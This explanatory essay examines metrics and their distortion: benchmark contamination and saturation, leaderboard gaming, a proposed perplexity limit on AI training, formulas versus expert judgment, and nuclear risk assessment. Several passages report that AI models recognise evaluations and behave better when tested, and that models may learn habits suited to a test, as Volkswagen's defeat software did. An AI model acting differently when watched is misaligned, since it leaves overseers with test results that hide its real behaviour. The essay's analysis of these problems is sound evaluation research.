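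The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index resembles a law school ranking. A panel of experts grades AI companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Between the summer and winter editions of 2025, Anthropic's overall mark went from 2.64 to 2.67 out of 4, and the mark of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, rose from 0.37 to 1.02. DeepSeek may have been reacting to its grade, but the indicators and the panel also changed between editions. A company can also gain marks by publishing a document or answering the questionnaire, without changing how it trains its models. Finding out whether the grades changed what companies do would take interviews inside them, like those at the law schools.

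The index may have weaker effects than the law school ranking. *U.S. News* influenced deans because applicants used its list, and AI customers probably care far less about safety grades. Less than three months after receiving the highest grade in the winter edition, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, although the index assesses companies' safety frameworks. A dean would have been reluctant to give up something that *U.S. News* counted. Reactivity is easier to find around tests of model capabilities, because a high rank on them attracts customers and investors.

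### Volkswagen

American regulators used to test a car's emissions by running it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and then turned the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of putting the software in about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States.

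The cheating began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, a test the software could not recognise. Stricter limits for the roller test would have achieved little, because the cars could meet almost any limit on the rollers.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Volkswagen adapted to the emissions test instead of its purpose, and warns that an AI model could do the same without anyone telling it to. Developers train models by rewarding whatever scores well, so a model can learn habits that suit a test even if no engineer wants it to. The article goes too far when it describes benchmarks in general as direct inputs to that reward, since developers try to keep many tests out of training. But they do not always succeed, and they look at the results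 of the tests they kept out before deciding what to train next.

Few AI evaluations test how systems perform in real use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, recommend comparing test results from before release with what happens once a system is in use, as drug regulators do when they collect reports of side effects. They cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. Companies and governments nevertheless use fixed benchmarks in release criteria, marketing, procurement rules and policy debates, which puts developers under pressure to score well on them.

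### How AI tests lose their value

The MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, is a good example of a benchmark that became less useful mainly because models improved. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent, and companies have largely stopped reporting their results.

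Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this process into a simple model:

score = quality + bias + (random error / validity)

Bias is any predictable gap between the score and real quality, including gaps caused by leaked questions. Validity depends on how well the questions separate the best current models. If validity falls by half, random error has twice the effect on the score. A question separates models best when its difficulty is close to what they can manage, and it loses power in proportion to its exposure, so a question with an exposure of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 keeps only 40 per cent of its power. This is a formal argument, not a measurement, but it explains why an old benchmark can produce a score that looks precise but measures quality poorly. Replacing the questions also becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write questions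 that are hard enough.

*Contamination* means that test questions or their answers have ended up in a model's training data. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this had happened with parts of several benchmarks it had used on GPT-4. Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing about a thousand new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the old questions tended to show a bigger drop. The strongest models showed little sign of contamination, which explains only a small part of the progress on that test.

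When companies can choose which leaderboard results to publish, they can pick the ones inflated by chance. The website Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many private versions there and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the best result among them will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any company could submit more versions.

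Meta also exploited the gap between the ranking and general usefulness. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that came second on the leaderboard in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site added it. Nathan Lambert, who trains and writes about language models, suggests in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that this keeps happening because raising a score, though expensive, is well understood, while nobody has as clear a method for building a meaningful test.

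Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with general ability, as Eriksson and colleagues noted. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues measured how closely the two are related by giving many models both ability and safety tests and combining the ability results into one capability score. Results on about half of the safety benchmarks followed that score closely. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. Results on some other safety tests were unrelated to ability or got worse as it rose. A test that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, since a model that knows more may really be more truthful.

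Test results are also harder to use when models recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use in a set of one thousand. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. By February 2026 the problem was affecting real assessments. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

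If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of harmful answers will be too low. Suppose it gives a harmful answer in 5 per cent of cases when it does not recognise a test and in none when it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.2 × 5, or 1 per cent, a fifth of the rate in real use. Evaluators could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but its output doesn't always show this.

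### A proposed speed limit for AI

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use *perplexity* to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how surprised the model was by the tokens that actually came next. If it had given three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, then

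log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.77

perplexity = e^0.77 ≈ 2.2

On average, this model was slightly less certain than someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower log-perplexity is better. Researchers also call it *pretraining loss* because they measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving as they want.

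Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so people can use a measure of prediction to anticipate them even when nobody knows what to test for. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects current ways of checking models to work less well by then, partly because models will recognise more tests.

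He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes as it works.

A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a cut-off based on training computation, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation and a perplexity limit would reflect those gains. In Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, a news report, Anthropic says that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with less than 10²⁶ operations. If that figure covers all the training that counts toward the threshold in California's law on frontier models, those models are below it.

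*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four weaknesses that Pachocki named in his own proposal. Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare. Perplexity has no direct connection to any particular danger, such as help with a weapon. It misses improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, so it's impossible to tell how much progress remains.

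One problem with comparing log-perplexity between companies is that it depends on how each company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 100-word passage, and the total surprise is 90 for each. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 90/100, or 0.90. If the other splits it into 130, its figure is 90/130, or 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on the variants of Goodhart's law, raised this objection on the forum LessWrong the day the proposal appeared. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would reach an unadjusted limit first. OpenAI staff answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead of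 tokens would remove most of the difference.

Private test data are a harder problem because each company measures perplexity on its own sample, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights. A sample of code may also make recent models look better than they are, since developers train them more heavily on code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a common test set fairly easily. But the third party would have to keep the set secret, since a published one could end up in training data, and every company would have to let it run their unreleased models.

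*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that a lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent on nine questions and 1 per cent on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.47 because perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Over billions of tokens, perplexity and accuracy usually improve together, so the problem matters more when comparing similar models than when tracking the long trend.

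### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve and described loss as an excellent research tool. He objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because it misses reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

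| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Zvi Mowshowitz had similarly pointed out from OpenAI's data, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable.

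Kaplan expects that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit meant to buy time for safety could therefore make models harder to control. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that companies could also spend the pause looking for better training methods. This would be an industry-wide example of Campbell's law, in which the limit distorts the work it is supposed to slow down.

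Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would escape the limit. Ivanov took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and adjusted their perplexity for differences in tokens. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. The result was nearly the same whether he measured perplexity on code or on web pages, which weakens the complaint about OpenAI's sample.

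On those figures, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which might still be worthwhile. But Ivanov measured the relationship when nobody was limiting perplexity and companies could divide their effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning as they liked. A limit would give them a strong reason to change that division. The 52 per cent is the kind of regularity that Goodhart warned in 1975 tends to collapse when used for control. The figure would probably be higher under a limit, though Ivanov says only that he is unsure whether his result would carry over.

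Companies could also cheat. They want to look capable on a leaderboard, but under a limit they would want to look less capable than they are, and a worse result is easy to produce. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing one, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice a missing letter, but a company could change its tokens or training method in ways that raise perplexity but have an innocent explanation. Kaplan thinks such changes would cost a company almost nothing. Replying to a similar objection on LessWrong, Manheim said most other measures would be easier to game.

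Kaplan has an interest in the argument, since a simple limit per token would bind his company first. That doesn't weaken his main evidence, which comes from OpenAI's own figures. He would instead track capability after all training is complete, using something like the Epoch index, along with direct tests of whether models can evade monitors and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. But contamination and saturation can distort an index built from benchmarks, and a model that recognises an evasion test might behave differently in it. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies, which would help with some of these problems.

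Larsen and colleagues, who think AI development should slow down now, support the perplexity limit despite its faults, mostly because a first standard could be improved. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and that a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up quickly. They would prefer to limit the research as well. They also point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether companies are complying.

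The perplexity figure would fix when a company must stop, but people would still have to judge whether a new way of monitoring models was good enough for the company to continue, and no agreed test exists for that. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume. He would prefer to limit the computation that companies use, or to make them wait before using each new model.

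## When do numbers decide better than people?

A perplexity limit would be easy to distort, and people would still have to judge when to lift it. These faults should be weighed against those of the alternative, which is usually a person or committee deciding without a number. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since the mid-twentieth century, and in most of the settings they studied, the formula did at least as well.

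### Formulas and clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who also treated patients, reviewed about twenty studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In each study, experts and a simple statistical rule predicted the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The experts clearly beat the rule in at most one of them.

Meehl compared two ways of combining information. *Mechanical prediction* combines the facts of a case by a fixed rule, so anyone who applies it gets the same answer. In *clinical prediction*, an expert weighs the facts mentally or discusses them with colleagues. A mechanical rule can still use an expert's impressions. A psychiatrist might rate a patient's hostility from 1 to 5, and the rule would determine how much the rating counts. People are fairly good at gathering such information but worse at combining it.

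In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of mechanical rules, in fields including medicine, mental health and education. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Only eight studies clearly favoured the experts, and the rest were split almost evenly between those that favoured the rule and near ties. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when the available information included an interview. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that in most of the eight exceptions the experts had more information than the rule.

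Inconsistency explains part of the result. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took the judgments of 29 clinicians, who had used personality tests to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients, and fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's answers. The sum captured only that clinician's own habits, but it was usually more accurate than the clinician, because it applied those habits in the same way every time. Suppose the steady part of an expert's forecasts has a correlation of 0.50 with what happens, and 30 per cent of the variation in her forecasts is random. Her actual forecasts will then have a correlation of

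0.50 × √0.70 ≈ 0.42

and a formula that copied her without the randomness would score 0.50.

Meehl also described when an expert should override the formula. Suppose it gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But people think they have found such exceptions far too often, and most of the exceptions they make worsen the forecast. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had heard the calls themselves, so they were better placed than most to recognise a real exception.

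### The bail simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known modern comparison. The study used records of about 750,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train a program to predict who would miss court if released, the only risk judges were meant to consider under New York law. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent. More than half of those released missed court, and over 60 per cent were arrested again.

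The researchers then simulated letting the program decide. If it jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would fall by up to 24.7 per cent. If it kept crime at the judges' level instead, it could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people. These figures count missed court dates as crimes, but other offences, including violent ones, fell too. The program could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

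Any such simulation has a serious problem, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. A judge may have jailed a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, which the records would not show. If the program recommended releasing him, the researchers would have to estimate his risk from released defendants with similar records, and they would probably underestimate it.

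Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved by using differences between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar defendants. In an invented example, the lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 miss court. The program starts with the lenient judge's 90 and picks the ten it considers riskiest, whom it would jail. If seven of those ten were among the 18 who missed court, the program would release 80 people, as the strict judge did, with 11 missed dates instead of 14. The outcomes are known for all 90 because the lenient judge released them.

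This comparison is sound, but it can only test the program's choices of additional people to jail. The researchers had to make assumptions to estimate the benefit of releasing people whom even lenient judges jailed, so the large fall in jailing is less certain than the program's skill at ranking defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that the result depends on what the decision is meant to achieve. A judge might jail a low-risk defendant because the alleged crime was terrible, which would count as an error if missed court dates were all that mattered.

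The simulated gains also depend entirely on judges following the program. When Kentucky gave its judges a recommendation and left them free to ignore it, they drifted back towards their old habits. A legislature that wants those gains would have to let the program displace the judges' own judgment.

### Treating like cases alike

A formula that is no more accurate than judges might still be fairer if it treats similar people alike. Congress created a commission in 1984 to reduce the differences between federal judges' sentences, and the commission's *Sentencing Guidelines* took effect in 1987. Their table had 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. Someone with little or no criminal record faced 33 to 41 months in prison at level 20 and 63 to 78 months at level 26. Judges had to stay within the range unless they found unusual circumstances that the commission had not adequately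 considered.

The guidelines probably made sentences somewhat more consistent. Just before they took effect, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same courthouse differed by about 17 per cent, or nearly five months. In the following years, the difference was about 11 per cent, or four months.

The Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory rather than binding in January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker on evidence that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, for which the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then decided that Booker had probably sold another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, and gave him 30 years. *Implementing 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a)(6) After Booker* (2006) explains that the Supreme Court objected because the guidelines required longer sentences based on facts that a judge had found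 only more likely than not, when a jury should have found them beyond reasonable doubt. The court expected Congress to respond, but Congress never did, according to the retrospective *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*.

*Booker* gave researchers a rare chance to see what happens when a binding number becomes advice. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and relied on the random assignment of cases within courthouses. Before the ruling, a defendant assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average could expect about three extra months in prison. After later rulings gave judges still more freedom, that difference doubled to about six months.

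Researchers who looked for other kinds of disparity viewed the advisory system more favourably. Ulmer, Light and Kramer (2011), in *"Liberation" of Federal Judges' Discretion in the Wake of the Booker/Fanfan Decision*, concluded that neither the influence of factors such as race and sex nor its variation between courts had grown. Both findings can be true, since judges can move apart in overall severity without treating Black and white defendants more differently.

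Critics of the binding guidelines also reject uniformity as the main test. For most of their history, the guidelines treated one gram of crack as equal to 100 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio that had little scientific support and mostly affected Black defendants. Judges who applied it were consistent. When the Supreme Court let them reject the ratio in 2007, some did and others didn't, so sentences varied more between judges, though many people would say the sentences had improved. Binding rules also gave more power to prosecutors, whose choice of charges largely determined the sentencing range and who did not have to explain that choice in court.

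Yang's finding is good evidence that a binding number makes officials more consistent. But consistency in sentencing can't show that the numbers are well chosen, because nobody can check a criminal sentence against a right answer the way researchers can check a prediction that someone will miss court.

### Protection from arbitrary power

A published number can also protect people from officials by making favouritism harder, as the EU's computation threshold does. Recent American policy on frontier AI models lacks such public criteria. An executive order on advanced AI, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, called for a classified measure of models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks and a channel through which developers could voluntarily show the government their models before release. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the order left "covered frontier models" undefined. The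 order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Officials had previously asked it to pause the release, without success. According to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the decision stemmed from a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way around Fable's safeguards, and was not based on formal testing or agreed thresholds. The article argues that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but says it is unclear whether this decision was about safety or the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic.

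The government lifted the controls after less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Another developer could not tell from this what its own model would have to do. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that companies could hardly regard such requests as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic.

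The administration finished its testing framework around 1 August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists what was still unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it. Large companies had read it, but open-source developers had largely been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued in September to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

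The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One record is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its public release. The government's grounds include national security and commercial confidentiality. The public therefore can't check whether officials chose the partners by any consistent standard. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that grants one political party early access before an election and refuses it to the other.

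The government has reasonable arguments on its side. If officials published the items in a classified hacking test, developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. A threshold written in advance might also have missed the problem with Fable, which came to light only after release. In an assessment published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen considers defining a covered model the hardest part of the order to carry out. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability it measures, the procedure, the deadline for a decision and the route of appeal.

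A number protects people only when someone independent can make officials keep to it, so publishing rules would not be enough. The order of 2 June was public, but its disclaimer about licensing did not protect Anthropic because the Commerce Department used a different legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company above the computation threshold can contest its status before the Commission and then in court. Public rules should also leave room for unexpected dangers. Tech Policy Press recommends using a trigger as an administrative screen, followed by tests of dangerous abilities, checks on later changes to a model and power to update the criteria.

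### What a good formula needs

Whether numbers are more accurate than expert judgment depends on conditions that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses who made good decisions under pressure. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situation contains reliable clues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Both conditions hold for a chess player and fail for someone forecasting a country's politics twenty years ahead.

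Kahneman and Klein also say a formula needs, among other things, a body of similar cases, an outcome that can be measured reliably, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete. A formula can do well where clues are too weak for people to learn from, because it gives a weak clue the same small weight every time. But its makers still need to know how past cases turned out. New York's bail decisions meet these conditions fairly well, since there are hundreds of thousands of them, most defendants' court dates come within months, and missing court means the same thing from one year to the next.

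Rare outcomes are hard to predict even with data on thousands of cases. Psychiatrists often sort patients into groups at higher and lower risk of suicide. Large et al., in *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients*, found that the odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high in the high-risk groups, with no improvement over time. If one lower-risk patient in 100 died by suicide, about 4.7 in 100 high-risk patients would. The high-risk category is informative, but a hospital that predicted suicide for everyone in it would be wrong about 95 per cent of them.

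Even when the conditions that favor formulas don't hold, experts may be no better than the formula. For example, a release committee that distrusts its hazard score has usually had no more feedback about catastrophes than the people who designed the test.

### Why clean tests cannot rule out rare disasters

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent:

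(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 uses, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. Even at that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could fail 100 times a day.

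Companies can run 30,000 automated prompts cheaply, but the calculation applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Anthropic's weapons trial gave each participant two days to write a plan. Running 30,000 trials like that would take one person roughly 240 years of work, and would still test only whether people can plan a weapon, not whether they can build one. Automated tests are weaker evidence because models may recognise them. If a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests and behaves better in those, only the other 20 per cent count, so the company needs 150,000 trials to get 30,000 that count.

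Attackers are a further problem because they try different wordings until one gets past the safeguards, and then they can reuse or share it. A model might answer 30,000 typical requests safely and still have a weakness that a determined person finds in an afternoon.

This pessimism may apply even to aviation, where regulators accept claims that certain failures will happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that neither tests nor calculations can establish such a figure. By the same rule, a clean record would have to last three billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

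Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the reliability of components, and small assumptions can change it enormously. Suppose an aircraft has two systems that can each do the same job, and each fails about once in 31,600 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours:

(1/31,600)² ≈ 1/1,000,000,000

If just 1 per cent of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a design error or a flock of birds, the rate of double failures is about

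0.01 × 1/31,600 ≈ 1/3,160,000

which is more than 300 times as high. Someone has to judge whether the share is 1 per cent or one in a million, and tests can't settle it. Tests of single components have similar gaps. When regulators fire dead birds into a jet engine, as Downer describes in earlier work, experts still argue about how many birds, of what size and at what speed, would represent a real flight.

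Airliners are extremely safe, which Downer credits to practice rather than to the calculation. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, fleets of similar aircraft fly for many millions of hours, and investigators study each crash so that engineers can fix its cause. A regulator might reply that the billion-hour target still makes engineers add backups and look for shared causes of failure, even if nobody can verify that a design meets it. That is a good reason to have the target, but it doesn't make the number sufficient evidence that a new kind of machine is safe.

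AI developers can rely much less on this kind of experience. They replace their models after months, and a new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, so the old model's clean record is only partial evidence that the new one is safe. They also can't learn how to prevent catastrophes by investigating the first few.

### Sorting AI decisions

Some common AI decisions meet the conditions much better than others.

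| Decision | Similar cases | Feedback | Stability of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a filter should block an ordinary spam message | Millions | Within hours, from users and reviewers | Good, with regular updates |
| Which of two versions of a model solves more customer problems | Thousands | Within days | Good until customers' needs change |
| Whether a defendant will miss court | Hundreds of thousands | Within months, but only for people released | Good |
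| Which developers must report to a regulator | Dozens | Slow | Declines as training becomes more efficient |
| Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | None with a known outcome | None, or too late | Poor, because tests saturate |
| Whether a model will act against its developer's intentions in real use | Few | Slow and incomplete | Poor, because models recognise tests |

Institutions can reasonably use numbers to settle the first two decisions, with people checking samples and handling complaints. In bail cases, a formula probably predicts better than most judges, but the law also has to specify what besides missed court dates should count. A defendant might also be entitled to a hearing before a judge, even if the judge predicts badly.

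A fixed cut-off is a sensible way to decide who must report to a regulator, even though this decision doesn't meet the conditions for accuracy. The cut-off is predictable, and a harmless developer caught by mistake only has to fill in some forms.

Every study in Meehl's tradition relied on outcomes that somebody could check, so this evidence gives little support to using a score to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It doesn't show that a release committee would do better, either. A company that distrusts its own later judgment might still be right to commit in advance to a cut-off on weapons-related tests of a model, but it would have to set the cut-off without knowing how much danger a given score represents.

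## How do nuclear regulators use risk numbers?

Accidents that melt a nuclear reactor's fuel are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency by counting them, so they calculate it instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, has tried for half a century to use the results as only one input among several in its decisions. It calls this approach *risk-informed*.

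### How the calculation works

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers start by listing events that could begin an accident, such as a power cut, a burst pipe or an earthquake, and estimate how often each one happens. They then draw a tree for each event. The tree forks at every safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree ends with either safely cooled fuel or a damaged reactor core.

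Engineers calculate the frequency of an accident path by multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each failure along the way. They add the frequencies of all the paths that damage the reactor core to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

In a hypothetical plant, an accident can start in only two ways. The plant loses grid power once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Its emergency generators then fail to start one time in 1,000, and in one out of ten of those failures, the crew doesn't restore power in time.

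0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005

A cooling pipe leaks badly once in 500 years, or 0.002 times a year, and the emergency cooling system fails in one of every 1,000 such leaks.

0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002

The plant's core damage frequency is the sum, 7 in a million per year, or about one accident in 143,000 years of operation. A real assessment covers far more paths. Its figure for the generators would come from another diagram, a fault tree, which works backwards from the generators failing to start to the flat batteries, blocked fuel lines and human mistakes that could cause the failure.

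Some of these inputs are much more reliable than others. Plants test their generators often, so engineers have good data on how often the generators fail to start. The one-in-ten figure for the crew is closer to an educated guess. The total also leaves out any path that nobody thought of.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full calculation of this kind for American reactors began in 1972, when the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, recruited the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen to lead it. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls the task mind-boggling because a reactor has thousands of safety components. The study cost $3 million, according to a history by the NRC. It came out in 1975, is often known by its document number, WASH-1400, and put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

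Some officials had wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The data were too limited for much certainty, but the summary presented the low probabilities very confidently. After heavy criticism, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones", according to another NRC history.

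Lewis explained the main complaint in *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme. His group had no reason to think that Rasmussen's risk estimate was too high or too low, but it was sure he had greatly understated the uncertainty. A regulator might reasonably relax on reading "one in 20,000", but would want to know what else protects the public on reading "somewhere between one in 2,000 and one in 200,000" (an invented range).

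In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. It also told its staff to use the method with caution. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor office, remembered a "chilling effect on the staff".

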